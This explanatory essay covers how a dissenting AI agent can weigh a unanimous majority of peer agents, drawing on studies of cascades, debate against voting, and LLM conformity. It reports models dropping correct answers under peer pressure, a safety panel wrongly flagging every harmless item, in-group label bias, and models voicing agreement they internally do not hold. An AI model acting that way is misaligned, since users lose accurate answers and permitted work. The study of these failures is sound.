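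Wang and colleagues tested the method with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on 4,158 questions in eight subjects. After four rounds, the agents were unanimously right on 3,434 questions and unanimously wrong on 586. The method flagged a unanimous answer if it found more than one plausible answer to the question, which happened in 81.9% of the wrong cases and 31.9% of the right ones. Unanimous answers were right 85% of the time overall, and about 96% of the time when they weren't flagged. But people would have had to review the 39% of unanimous answers that were flagged, most of which were right.

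The results varied greatly by subject. In law, the method flagged almost everything, including 95.9% of the correct unanimous answers. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong unanimous answers.

A much simpler rule, flagging any answer with an average probability below 95%, did almost as well. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones. Conformal prediction adds the coverage guarantee and a shortlist for the person who decides, but it detects a wrong consensus mainly through the agents' stated probabilities.

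### What an agent can infer without known answers

| Method | Information it uses besides the current votes | Needs known answers? | Can it flag a particular unanimous answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent deficit | Votes on many other questions | Yes, to correct for accuracy and difficulty | No |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Agents' predictions of the vote | No | No |
| Minority Sentinel | Debate logs | Yes | No |
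| Abstention | Each agent's record | Yes | No |
| Conformal prediction | Agents' stated probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed confidence threshold | Agents' stated probabilities | No, but its error rate is then unknown | Yes |

Without known correct answers to check against, an agent can use a fixed confidence threshold as a precaution, but it can't tell how many wrong answers will pass it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that their models' stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, so a threshold that works for one panel may fail for another.

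An agent can sometimes estimate its peers' accuracy from how often they agree. If two equally accurate agents err independently and agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions, they must each be right either 70% or 30% of the time. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends a more elaborate method of this kind, the Dawid–Skene model, to language models. But shared errors inflate the simple estimate. If two agents are each 70% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 79% of questions, and the same calculation puts their accuracy at 88%.

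Comparing pairs of agents is more useful for finding near-copies. If two of the seven agree on almost every question, including those on which the other five disagree, the dissenter has good reason to count them as one agent. Pairwise comparison can't reveal a blind spot that all seven share equally, because no pair would stand out. The random-string test also needs no answer key, but nobody has shown that agreement on meaningless strings predicts shared mistakes on real questions.

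Often the best option is to obtain some known answers. If an agent checks 59 randomly chosen past cases in which its peers were unanimous and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that their unanimous answers to such questions are wrong less than 5% of the time. To establish an error rate below one in 1,000 at the same confidence, it would have to check about 3,000 cases without finding a mistake. A few dozen checks may be enough for routine decisions, but when an action could do serious harm, checking the answer itself will usually be easier than showing that the peers are reliable enough.

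## Whether discussion adds anything to a vote

An agent that can't check an answer may still be able to find out how its peers reached it. Suppose the seven agents that answered B discussed the question first. Their discussion may have brought out a fact that settles it, or spread one agent's mistake to the other six. The count is seven to one either way, so the dissenter needs to know whether agreement after discussion deserves more or less weight than the votes before it.

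### When agents answer in turn

The simplest way for agents to communicate is to answer one after another, each seeing the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this can start an *information cascade*, in which everyone after a certain point ignores their own evidence and repeats the earlier answer.

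Suppose A and B seem equally plausible at first, and each of the seven agents privately works out an answer that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each agent announces whichever answer it now considers more likely.

1. The first agent's private answer is B, so it announces B. Everyone can infer what its private answer was.
2. The second agent's private answer is also B, so it announces B. Had its private answer been A, the evidence would have been tied, and we assume it would then have announced A. Everyone can therefore infer its private answer too.
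3. The third agent sees two B's. Even if its private answer is A, the odds on B are (0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) = 2.3, so it announces B. It would have announced B in any case, so nobody learns anything from it.
4. The fourth agent knows this and is in the same position as the third. So are the fifth, sixth and seventh.

Seven agents have announced B, but their announcements reveal only two private answers. The odds on B are therefore (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4, a probability of 84.5%. If all seven had answered B separately, the odds would be (0.7/0.3)^7 = 377, or 99.7%. When the dissenter also counts its own answer, A, the probability of B falls to 70% after the cascade and 99.4% after separate votes.

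A longer line of agents doesn't help much. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first, so a cascade begins with the first pair that agrees. That pair is right with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5%. An endless line of agents is therefore less reliable than a majority of seven separate votes, which is right 87.4% of the time. If the second agent tossed a coin whenever the evidence was tied, the seven B's would be even less reliable, with about a 75% chance of being right.

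Every agent in the line has reasoned correctly, but the group loses information because its members announce only their conclusions. If the third agent also reported that its own work had pointed to A, the fourth could take that into account.

### Why talk may leave beliefs where they were

In multi-agent debate, the agents all answer at once instead of in turn. Choi, Zhu and Li argue in *Debate or Vote* (2025) that most of the benefit comes from the final vote and that discussion adds very little.

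In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. In each round the agent picks an answer at random, with probabilities that on average equal its beliefs. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each. If α is the agent's old count for an answer, S is the sum of all its old counts, c is the number of agents that gave the answer and n is the number of answers it read, then

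new belief = (α + c) / (S + n).

Mathematicians know this process as Pólya's urn. You draw a ball from an urn, then put it back with another of the same color. Suppose an agent's urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It now reads one answer from an agent with the same beliefs. With probability 0.6 that answer is right, and the agent's belief rises to 4/6, or 0.667. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the belief falls to 3/6, or 0.5. The average is

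0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6,

exactly where the agent started. Reading five answers gives the same result, because on average three of them are right and (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) is also 0.6.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if that belief always equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. Agents that read only some of the others may not, though Choi and colleagues expect short debates of this kind to stay close to it. If the agents differ but all read each other, individual beliefs may drift, but the group's pooled belief is still a martingale.

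The theorem is about the average agent's belief, and the group's vote can get worse while that average stays fixed. The following figures come from applying the model to five agents that start with three-and-two urns and read each other's answers once.

| | First vote | Vote after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one agent is right | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the majority is right | 68.3% | 66.7% |
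| How often all five agree | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is right | 88% | 84% |

Discussion makes the agents agree more often because they all add the same answers to their counts. Their second votes are no longer independent, so a unanimous second vote is weaker evidence than a unanimous first vote.

The model's main weakness is that an agent adds one to its count for every answer it reads, however good or bad the reasons behind it. Because the model leaves out arguments, the theorem can't prove that reading them is useless. It shows what to expect from agents that only count answers, and experiments are needed to determine how closely language models resemble them.

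### Debates against votes

Choi and colleagues compared discussion with voting on seven sets of questions, using five copies of one model at a time. The copies debated for two, three or five rounds. In some debates every agent read all the other agents' responses, in some it read only a few, and in some a central agent combined the responses. These are average accuracies over the seven sets.

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Best form of debate | Worst form of debate |
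|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 56.7% |

The vote had the highest average score for both models. Debate scored higher on some sets, such as common-sense questions, where Qwen scored up to 85.7% after debate and 83.0% by vote. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gained nothing from debate on the two sets where the researchers tried it.

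Some of the losses were greater than the theorem predicts. On simple arithmetic, the vote among Qwen agents was right 99% of the time. After three rounds of discussion in which each agent read all the others' responses, the group was right only 67% of the time, below a single agent's 81%. If discussion were a martingale, the average agent would have stayed as accurate as before, so here discussion seems to have misled the agents.

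The researchers also tried to steer debate towards correct answers. When they used the answer key to stop agents abandoning right answers, average accuracy after five rounds reached 82.9%. Without the key, they used the majority's answer instead. In one version an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority's, and in another it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. By making agents rely more on the majority, these rules raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to between 75% and 76%, which is still slightly below the plain vote.

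### When debate can beat a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They prove that debate makes a group more likely to be right than a fixed set of votes does. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions.

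In the model of Hu and colleagues, an agent treats each response as evidence about the idea that produced it. A response that fits the truth much better than any alternative changes the agent's belief a lot, and a vague response hardly changes it. Suppose seven agents argue for B, and each argument is 1.5 times as likely to appear if B is true. One dissenter gives a short proof of A, which is 1,000 times as likely to appear if A is true. The seven arguments together favor B by 1.5^7, or about 17 to one, but the proof favors A by 1,000 to one, so A ends up about 59 times as likely as B. In the urn model, the same eight responses would count as seven to one for B.

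The proof requires that at least one agent starts with a response of this kind, which Yoa and colleagues call a correct seed, and that the agents can recognise it. If they found a fluent mistake as convincing as a proof, the same process would spread the mistake. One of the theorems shows only that a group with a correct seed does better in the next round than a group without one. That alone isn't a reason to prefer discussion to a vote, and Hu and colleagues need further conditions to prove that debate does better.

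Yoa and colleagues use the idea to decide when an agent should consult others at all. One agent answers alone, and it turns to a peer only if the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest that it was unsure. They prove that this raises accuracy by at least

(chance that the agent is unsure) × (chance that a consulted peer supplies a correct seed) × (improvement from reading it).

If those are 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, the gain is at least three points. But the proof assumes that consulting peers who have no correct seed does no harm on average, which is a large assumption because the main danger of discussion is being misled by such peers.

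Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried two changes to debate. The first was to start with more varied answers, by drawing ten from a model and choosing five that included as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent began with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

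The second change was to have agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to train them both to state it accurately and to use the figures that others gave. The urn shows why this could work. Suppose a right answer comes with enough confidence to add two balls, while a wrong one adds only one. An agent with three right balls and two wrong ones then has an expected belief of

0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.63

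after reading one answer, up from 0.6. If wrong answers are the confident ones, the expected belief falls to 0.57. Confidence therefore helps only if it tends to go with being right, and the untrained models that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested were poor at judging this.

Zhu and colleagues compared each method with a majority vote on eight sets of questions for each of the two models, which makes 16 comparisons. (Two of the eight sets are parts of a third.)

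| Form of debate | Times it beat the vote | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 16 | −2.6 points |
| Varied first answers | 11 of 16 | +1.1 points |
| Trained confidence | 15 of 16 | +1.9 points |
| Both changes | 16 of 16 | +2.5 points |

This is good evidence that debate can beat a vote, although the margin is small and some of it may come from the extra training. The researchers trained the debating agents on questions from most of these sets, while the voters appear to have been untrained. But training alone doesn't explain the whole gain. When the researchers used varied first answers and trained agents to pick the best one without stating confidence, debate beat the vote in only eight comparisons. Agents trained to state their confidence also improved on the two sets left out of training. On one of these, which contains graduate-level science questions,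 Llama scored 35.2% by debate and 29.0% by vote.

### How discussion spreads mistakes

Debates among models of unequal ability can go badly even when the stronger models are in the majority. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into groups of three in every combination. Each group voted on 100 questions from each of three sets, debated for two rounds and voted again. The researchers repeated this five times.

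Accuracy fell with debate in 21 of the 30 comparisons. On common-sense questions it fell for all ten groups, by an average of 3.4 points. It fell by the same average on a test of broad knowledge, where a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents dropped from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics it rose by an average of only 0.3 points. Arithmetic steps are easier to check than common-sense judgments, so agents may have been better at telling good arguments from bad ones in mathematics.

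The five largest gains, all of three points or more, came in groups where one model was clearly stronger than the other two. We would expect this if an agent that starts with the correct answer sometimes persuades the others. But such groups didn't always improve. A group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Mistral agents lost accuracy on all three datasets, by as much as seven points. Even when debate improved a group's accuracy, the group often still scored lower than its best member alone. For example, one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents improved from 88.4% to 92.8% on school mathematics, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2%.

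Wynn and colleagues found that agents moved from right answers to wrong ones during debate more often than the reverse. They suspect that training models to please people also makes them too willing to agree with other agents. Debate can also strengthen preferences that agents share. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *On Bias Amplification and Resistance in Multi-Agent Based LLM-as-Judge* that it sharply amplified the biases of model judges, including those towards longer answers and popular ones.

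A single shared message can make a vote unreliable, even without a full debate. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested how six open models judged whether prompts, replies and descriptions of actions were unsafe. Each model judged an item alone and then again after reading six short statements from supposed peers. The researchers wrote these statements, so the models never saw the panel's real votes. The next table shows how often the models and their majority wrongly flagged harmless items.

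| What the models saw | Average model | Majority of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who declined to comment | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who called the item unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

In the first two conditions, the majority vote corrected many individual mistakes. When the peers called harmless items unsafe, the panel flagged all 1,483 of them, including a question about the best way to gut a fish. The jury theorem worked in reverse here because most members were now more likely to be wrong than right. One of the six models was largely unaffected by the message, but the other five outvoted it.

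Models that disagreed with the peers switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17% of the time, so the panel's rate of missing harmful items rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. A dissenter might reasonably trust such a panel more when it resists pressure to be cautious than when it gives in to it. Still, the result shows how a panel can perform well in tests where its members work separately and then fail in a system that gives them all the same summary.

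### Late agreement is weaker than early agreement

In Kota's prediction-market study, separate votes weighted by confidence were right 83.4% of the time, compared with 76.1% for votes after one round of discussion. Kota attributes the drop to confident but mistaken agents persuading the others, but the detailed results suggest a different explanation.

The agents changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers after reading each other's reasons. They went from right to wrong 45 times and from wrong to right 43 times, and a net loss of two right answers can't explain a gap of seven points. The agents in the discussion group were already less accurate before they read anything from each other. When all three gave the same first answer, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for unanimous agents in the separate votes. This difference may be due to different prompts.

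The two procedures gave opposite verdicts on 154 questions, but the agents revised answers on only 83 questions in total, so at least 71 of those differences can't have come from discussion. The measured effect of discussion was close to zero, much as the martingale theorem predicts.

The study is more useful for what it reveals about the timing of agreement.

| When the three agents agreed | Questions | Final answer right |
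|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 1,002 | 80.2% |
| Only after discussion | 58 | 56.9% |
| Never | 129 | 52.7% |

Agreement reached through discussion was only slightly more reliable than a split vote, and with just 58 questions, the difference could easily be chance. Questions on which agents first disagree tend to be hard, and they remain hard after one agent gives way, so the discussion probably didn't make these answers worse. Someone who saw only the final answers couldn't tell which 58 of the 1,060 unanimous verdicts deserved much less trust.

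### Does it matter who talks to whom?

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that changing which agents can read each other did little to prevent a false consensus in tests of eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters each.

In the standard mathematical model of opinions in a network, each agent moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbors'. An agent's opinion therefore stays within the range of opinions it has seen, and if influence is balanced, the group's average never changes. To test this, Dhayalkar gave each model a chat history in which it had stated its confidence in a claim, then showed it a peer's confidence and measured its new confidence. The claims included true statements, common myths and unsettled questions.

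The models often broke both rules. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new opinions fell outside the range between the two opinions the model had seen. Some of this drift also occurred without a peer, but 4% to 38% remained after Dhayalkar allowed for it. When the model and the peer disagreed substantially, the model moved further away from the peer in 5% to 24% of cases.

Small shifts in confidence add up over many exchanges. If each round raises a group's average confidence in a false claim by two percentage points, a group that starts at 30% will reach 90% after 30 rounds. Dhayalkar fitted a rule to the behavior of each of eight models and simulated networks of 10,000 agents. The groups' final average confidence depended on the model and the wording of the messages, while how the agents were connected explained almost none of the variation. With four of the models, the groups usually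 came to believe the false claims.

Dhayalkar also ran discussions among 12 real agents. On false claims, groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents ended with an average confidence of 73%, Gemma-3-4B agents with 79% and Llama-3.1-8B agents with 14%. Changing the network moved a model's final confidence by 11 points at most, while changing the model moved it by up to 82 points. These discussions covered only two false claims, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

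Llama's confidence rose on true claims and fell on false ones during the discussion. The discussion may have caused this, or Llama may have been reverting to the answers it would have given if Dhayalkar had not planted each agent's starting opinion. To find out whether discussion added anything, one would have to compare the group's final answer with the answers the agents would have given alone.

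### What to ask for before deferring

A dissenter should ask what each of the other seven agents answered before seeing any other answer, and what new evidence came out afterwards. The next table shows how much this can matter. In each case, the final vote is seven to one for B, and the agents' private answers are independent and each right 70% of the time.

| What the dissenter learns | Chance that B is right |
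|---|---|
| All seven answered B separately | 99.4% |
| They answered in turn, and a cascade began after two B's | 70% |
| They first split four to three for B, and the three then gave in because they were outnumbered | 50% |
| They first split four to three for B, and then found a new document that points to the right answer 90% of the time | 90% |

In the last two cases, the first answers are tied four to four once the dissenter's own A is counted. Agents who gave in only because they were outnumbered add nothing to the votes that outnumbered them. The document does add something, and it would add just as much if it had changed nobody's mind. So the dissenter should ask to see the document instead of asking how many agents it convinced.

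An agent that changed its mind after checking an argument provides more evidence than one that copied the answer, but less than one that reached it independently, because checking can miss some mistakes. If several agents switched because of the same argument, they may all have missed the same flaw, so the dissenter shouldn't count each switch as a new vote.

Sometimes discussion deserves far more weight than the first vote. In a hidden profile, the deciding fact may come out only when the agents talk, and a dissenter that counted only first answers would ignore it.

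Developers can keep both kinds of information by recording every agent's first answer before discussion begins. Without that record, the dissenter may be able to start fresh copies of its peers and ask each one the question alone, then add the new evidence without revealing what any other agent concluded from it. Any fault in that evidence will still affect all the copies' votes, but the copies can't be influenced by seeing each other agree.

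## Whether models can tell a right majority from a wrong one

Even when developers know when an agent should defer, they still have to get it to do so. A model will follow wrong majorities as readily as right ones if it switches its answer whenever it is outnumbered, but it will learn nothing from its peers if it never switches. Researchers can measure where a model falls between these extremes by running experiments in which they control whether the peers are right.

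### The standard experiment

The design comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the 1950s he asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. His subjects repeated the wrong answer about 32% of the time. With a language model, the experimenter asks a question, notes the answer, then says that several peers all chose a different answer and asks again. The experimenter usually invents the peers and their answers.

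*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* reports such tests on 23 open models, each facing up to four peers. Resistance is the share of right answers a model kept when the peers all gave the same wrong answer, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrected when the peers all gave the right one.

| Question set | Resistance | Receptivity | Right answers dropped for the peers' wrong one |
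|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 74.9% | 59.6% | 22.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.1% | 70.0% | 54.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8% | 94.3% | 71.0% |

On MMLU, the models were 2.6 times as likely to adopt the peers' answer when it was right as when it was wrong. On the other two sets, the ratio was only 1.3. By Goldman's test for followers, a model that switches to its peers' answer on a GPQA question therefore adds very little to the evidence those peers already provide.

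The peers looked the same whether they were right or wrong, so any difference in how the models responded must come from the models' own knowledge. Models conformed less in subjects they knew well, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 MMLU subjects. A model's size made no difference. Some of the right answers that models abandoned were only lucky guesses. But even when a model had kept its right answer against one wrong peer, four wrong peers made it abandon that answer 14.7% of the time on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

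How the peers presented their answers had a modest effect on conformity. On MMLU, a one-line reason raised it from 22.8% to 24.9%, and expressing certainty lowered it to 18.6%.

### Standing firm has a price

The same study tested five prompts meant to reduce conformity. Devil's Advocate adds a peer who gives a different wrong answer. Reflection asks the model to reconsider, and Empowered Persona encourages it to think for itself. The researchers wrote another prompt, Anchored Reconsideration, to avoid making models stubborn. It tells the model to favor neither the majority nor its own first answer, and to switch only for a reason it can name.

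The table shows how each prompt changed the results on MMLU. The last column is calculated from the other two and covers disagreements in which either the model or its peers are right. A prompt raises accuracy only if the peers are right less often than the figure in that column.

| Prompt | Resistance | Receptivity | Helps only if the peers are right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 points | −3.7 points | 29% of the time |
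| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 47% |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 32% |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 34% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | 31% |

Every prompt that made models better at resisting wrong peers also made them worse at accepting right ones. On each question set, a straight line fitted to the average scores for the five prompts and for no prompt explains 80% to 90% of the variation.

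In the running example, the seven peers are 71% likely to be right even if their errors have a correlation of 0.4. At that rate, all five prompts would make the dissenter less accurate. The prompts make more sense where peers who unanimously disagree with the model are likely to be wrong most of the time, for example because an attacker is planting answers.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering was the one partial exception. In the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the subjects that depend on recall, neither changed much. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning lowered receptivity, as the other prompts did. The researchers sorted the subjects into these two groups after seeing a pattern in their results, which weakens the finding, although someone unfamiliar with the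 study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

This exception makes sense because a successful derivation gives a model new evidence about which answer is right, while a prompt can only change how much weight it gives its own answer compared with its peers'. The models had 14 to 70 billion parameters and could write at most 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, so today's leading models can probably derive answers to many more questions.

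### Why a filter has the same problem

A developer might let the model revise freely and then undo only the harmful revisions. Hu explains in *One Axis, No Brake* that this is hard because a revision is harmful if the model's first answer was right, so a filter for harmful revisions would have to identify correct first answers.

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three peers chose the opposite answer, and the model switched to it. A filter could have blocked the switch only if it could identify the correct direction of heat flow.

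Hu measured how well models' confidence and internal activity indicated whether their first answers were right, using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect signal scores 100%. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 64% and 89%. A filter strict enough to block about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the helpful ones. A classifier trained on the reasons models gave for revising scored 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

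Hu also adjusted the models' internal activity along the direction that best separated their right answers from their wrong ones. This changed how often the models revised their answers, but within the usable range, harmful and helpful revisions rose and fell together.

Hu's argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out every filter. The models saw only how many peers disagreed and, in some tests, how confident those peers were. An agent that also knows its peers' track records, or knows that they all read the same misleading page, has more evidence about whether its own answer was right. Hu's definition also counts any change from a wrong answer as helpful, even though the new answer may also be wrong on a multiple-choice question.

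When whole groups of agents revised their answers this way, the result depended on their initial answers. On questions about popular misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, while groups that began mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time. Increasing the group size from six to 24 agents made no difference. Correct minorities lost to wrong majorities 71% to 100% of the time.

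A vote before the discussion would also have gone against most of these minorities, but it would have recorded the split. The turning point was below half, at about 36% to 39% of agents starting with the right answer, probably because wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are spread over several options, so the right answer can lead without a majority.

The groups were small and consisted mostly of copies of small open models. Hu found that a unanimously wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a divided one. Any summary of peers' views that a system shows its agents should therefore include the minority's answer.

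### Repetition without a speaker

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested whether models change their answers because of their peers or would do so after reading the same words with no speakers attached. Six small open models answered questions from seven sets, then read six unattributed lines saying "The answer is" followed by a wrong option, and answered again.

| What the model read before answering again | Right answers abandoned |
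|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines naming an option that didn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines naming a wrong option, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same option from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same option from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the lines had no speaker, and attributing them to numbered people made them slightly less persuasive. In a further test with two of the models, one unattributed line overturned 91.6% of right answers, while six different named speakers overturned 62.7%, so the models clearly weren't counting independent opinions.

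Some of these changes may have little to do with the answer the lines repeat. When the six unattributed lines gave the right answer, models that had already answered correctly still abandoned it 25.7% of the time. Part of the effect is therefore probably small models reacting to a strange prompt. The study of 23 larger models had no comparable test without a speaker, so its figures may also include such reactions.

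### Labels that point the wrong way

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that models tended to give more weight to peers from their own model family. They showed 12 open models the answers of seven peers who all made the same mistake, and varied what the models were told about the peers. Counting only independent opinions would mean giving peers from the same family slightly less weight, because their errors are slightly more like the model's own.

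| Who the wrong peers were | Model's own group | The other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants or humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same model family or GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| "Group Blue" or "Group Green" | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The percentages show how often the models adopted the wrong answer, which was 13.3% of the time without labels. The increase for peers of the same model family was not statistically significant, but the decrease for GPT models was. The effect of the colors is the clearest sign of bias, since being in Group Green is unrelated to whether an agent is right.

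In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the models, conformity instead rose to 21.4% when seven peers from their own group were wrong and one from the other group was right. The outsider's correct answer seems to have made the models more likely to repeat their group's mistake.

When the models reasoned before answering, conformity to unlabeled peers fell to 6.7% and most of the effects of identity disappeared. A developer can also leave out labels that carry no information about reliability, but an agent should be able to use the ones that do. The models in this study conformed more to peers described as safety-aligned (19.6%) than to peers described as not safety-aligned (6.2%), but they had no way to check the description, so an attacker could falsely claim to be safety-aligned.

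### How plausible the other answer is

Leading models conform too, at least when the alternative is reasonable. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in sentences such as "Despite the chaos in the emergency room, the surgeon remained ______ throughout the long operation." Repeating this 100 times per sentence showed which words each model preferred.

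The model then chose among four words, both alone and after reading that other participants had all picked a word it liked less. With ten participants, the share of choices going to that word rose by these amounts on average:

- 49 percentage points if the model had often written the word itself
- 30 points if it had never written the word but the meaning was close to its favorite
- 24 points if the meaning was somewhat close
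- 0 points if the meaning was far from its favorite

A single participant produced a shift of 22 points toward words the model had often written, and going from five to ten participants made little difference. The models varied widely. With ten participants, the shift toward these words was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The experiment covered only ten sentences. Several words may fit each blank, so following the group wasn't necessarily a mistake. It is reasonable for a model to be easily persuaded when two options seem almost equally good. But a wrong answer can also seem almost as good as the right one, and a model that is easily persuaded may then adopt it.

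### Why shared misconceptions are the most persuasive

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a formula for how a suggestion changes a model's answer. In simplified form it is

new odds = (old odds)^w × push.

The odds compare the suggested answer with the right one. The push is the effect of the suggestion, and w is the weight the model gives to its earlier view. An ideal reasoner would have a w of 1, but in nine models doing arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so all nine gave their earlier views too little weight.

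Suppose w is 0.5, so the model takes the square root of its initial odds, and a suggestion multiplies the result by five. The model gives the right answer a probability of 50%, a tempting mistake 40% and an unusual mistake 1%. If someone suggests the tempting mistake, its odds against the right answer rise from 0.8 to √0.8 × 5 = 4.5, and the model will probably adopt it. If someone suggests the unusual mistake, its odds rise from 0.02 to √0.02 × 5 = 0.7, so the right answer remains more likely.

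An ideal reasoner would also be easier to persuade of something it already half-believed, but it would give less weight to a peer's vote for an answer the peer often gives by mistake. Suppose a peer is right 70% of the time, gives a tempting wrong answer 25% of the time, and gives an unusual wrong answer 1% of the time. Its vote for the tempting answer multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.7/0.25 = 2.8, while its vote for the unusual answer multiplies them by 0.7/0.01 = 70.

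Correlated peers are therefore the most misleading, because they suggest the mistakes that the model is most likely to accept. The model should discount those suggestions most.

To test how readily models accept their own typical mistakes, Kawada and Kellis asked each model the same arithmetic problems many times and noted its most common wrong answer to each. They then showed the model that answer and attributed it to a user or a tool such as a calculator. The nine models adopted it 65% to 99% of the time. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own typical mistake 65% of the time, but other wrong answers of similar size only 6% of the time.

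On most of these problems, the model already gave its typical mistake a higher probability than the right answer, so the suggestion often confirmed a mistake rather than causing one. Applying these results to panels is an inference, because the suggestions didn't come from a panel of peers. A second message that agreed with the first had less effect than the first, and exact repeats had little effect.

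Whether a source is worth consulting also depends on how good the model is without it. Let G be the model's accuracy alone, P₊ its accuracy after a right suggestion and P₋ its accuracy after a wrong one. A source that is right with probability r helps if

r > (G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋).

In one set of results, near-miss wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4%. If right suggestions instead raised it to 95%, a source would have to be right more than 74% of the time to improve the model's accuracy, so a single peer that was right 70% of the time would make it worse. But on problems that models almost never solved alone, near-miss wrong suggestions raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%.

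### Knowing better and going along

Anyone who wants agents to judge the reasons has to assume that an agent will act on a mistake it notices. Kawada and Kellis found that models often don't. They gave 12 models logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. When asked to check bad solutions and allowed to show their work, 11 of the models rejected at least 90% of them. When the same bad solutions came as suggestions, all 12 models adopted them at least 93% of the time. Qwen3-32B rejected every bad solution when checking and adopted every one when solving.

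Most models reasoned very little before answering, although they were allowed to. Gemma-4-31B did reason on some science problems, and it adopted wrong suggestions 45% of the time when it reasoned least and 21% of the time when it reasoned most. A developer could therefore make checking suggestions a separate step and require the agent to use the result.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined the internal activity of models that had gone along with a wrong majority. It used questions with an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The middle step is Spain and the answer is Madrid. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, which was the answer to a different question. Ni and Zou used a tool that estimates which words a model's internal activity is preparing it to say, and checked whether the original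 middle step was still among the top 100 words.

The table shows how much more often this was true than for an unrelated place. The last two columns include only models that had switched to the peers' answer.

| Model | How often it gave in | Original step still detectable | With its earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | +85 points | +43 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | +22 | +29 |
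| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | +24 | +37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | +3 | +25 |

A model can state the majority's answer while its internal activity still contains a step toward its own answer. A unanimous final vote may therefore make the agents seem to agree more than they do.

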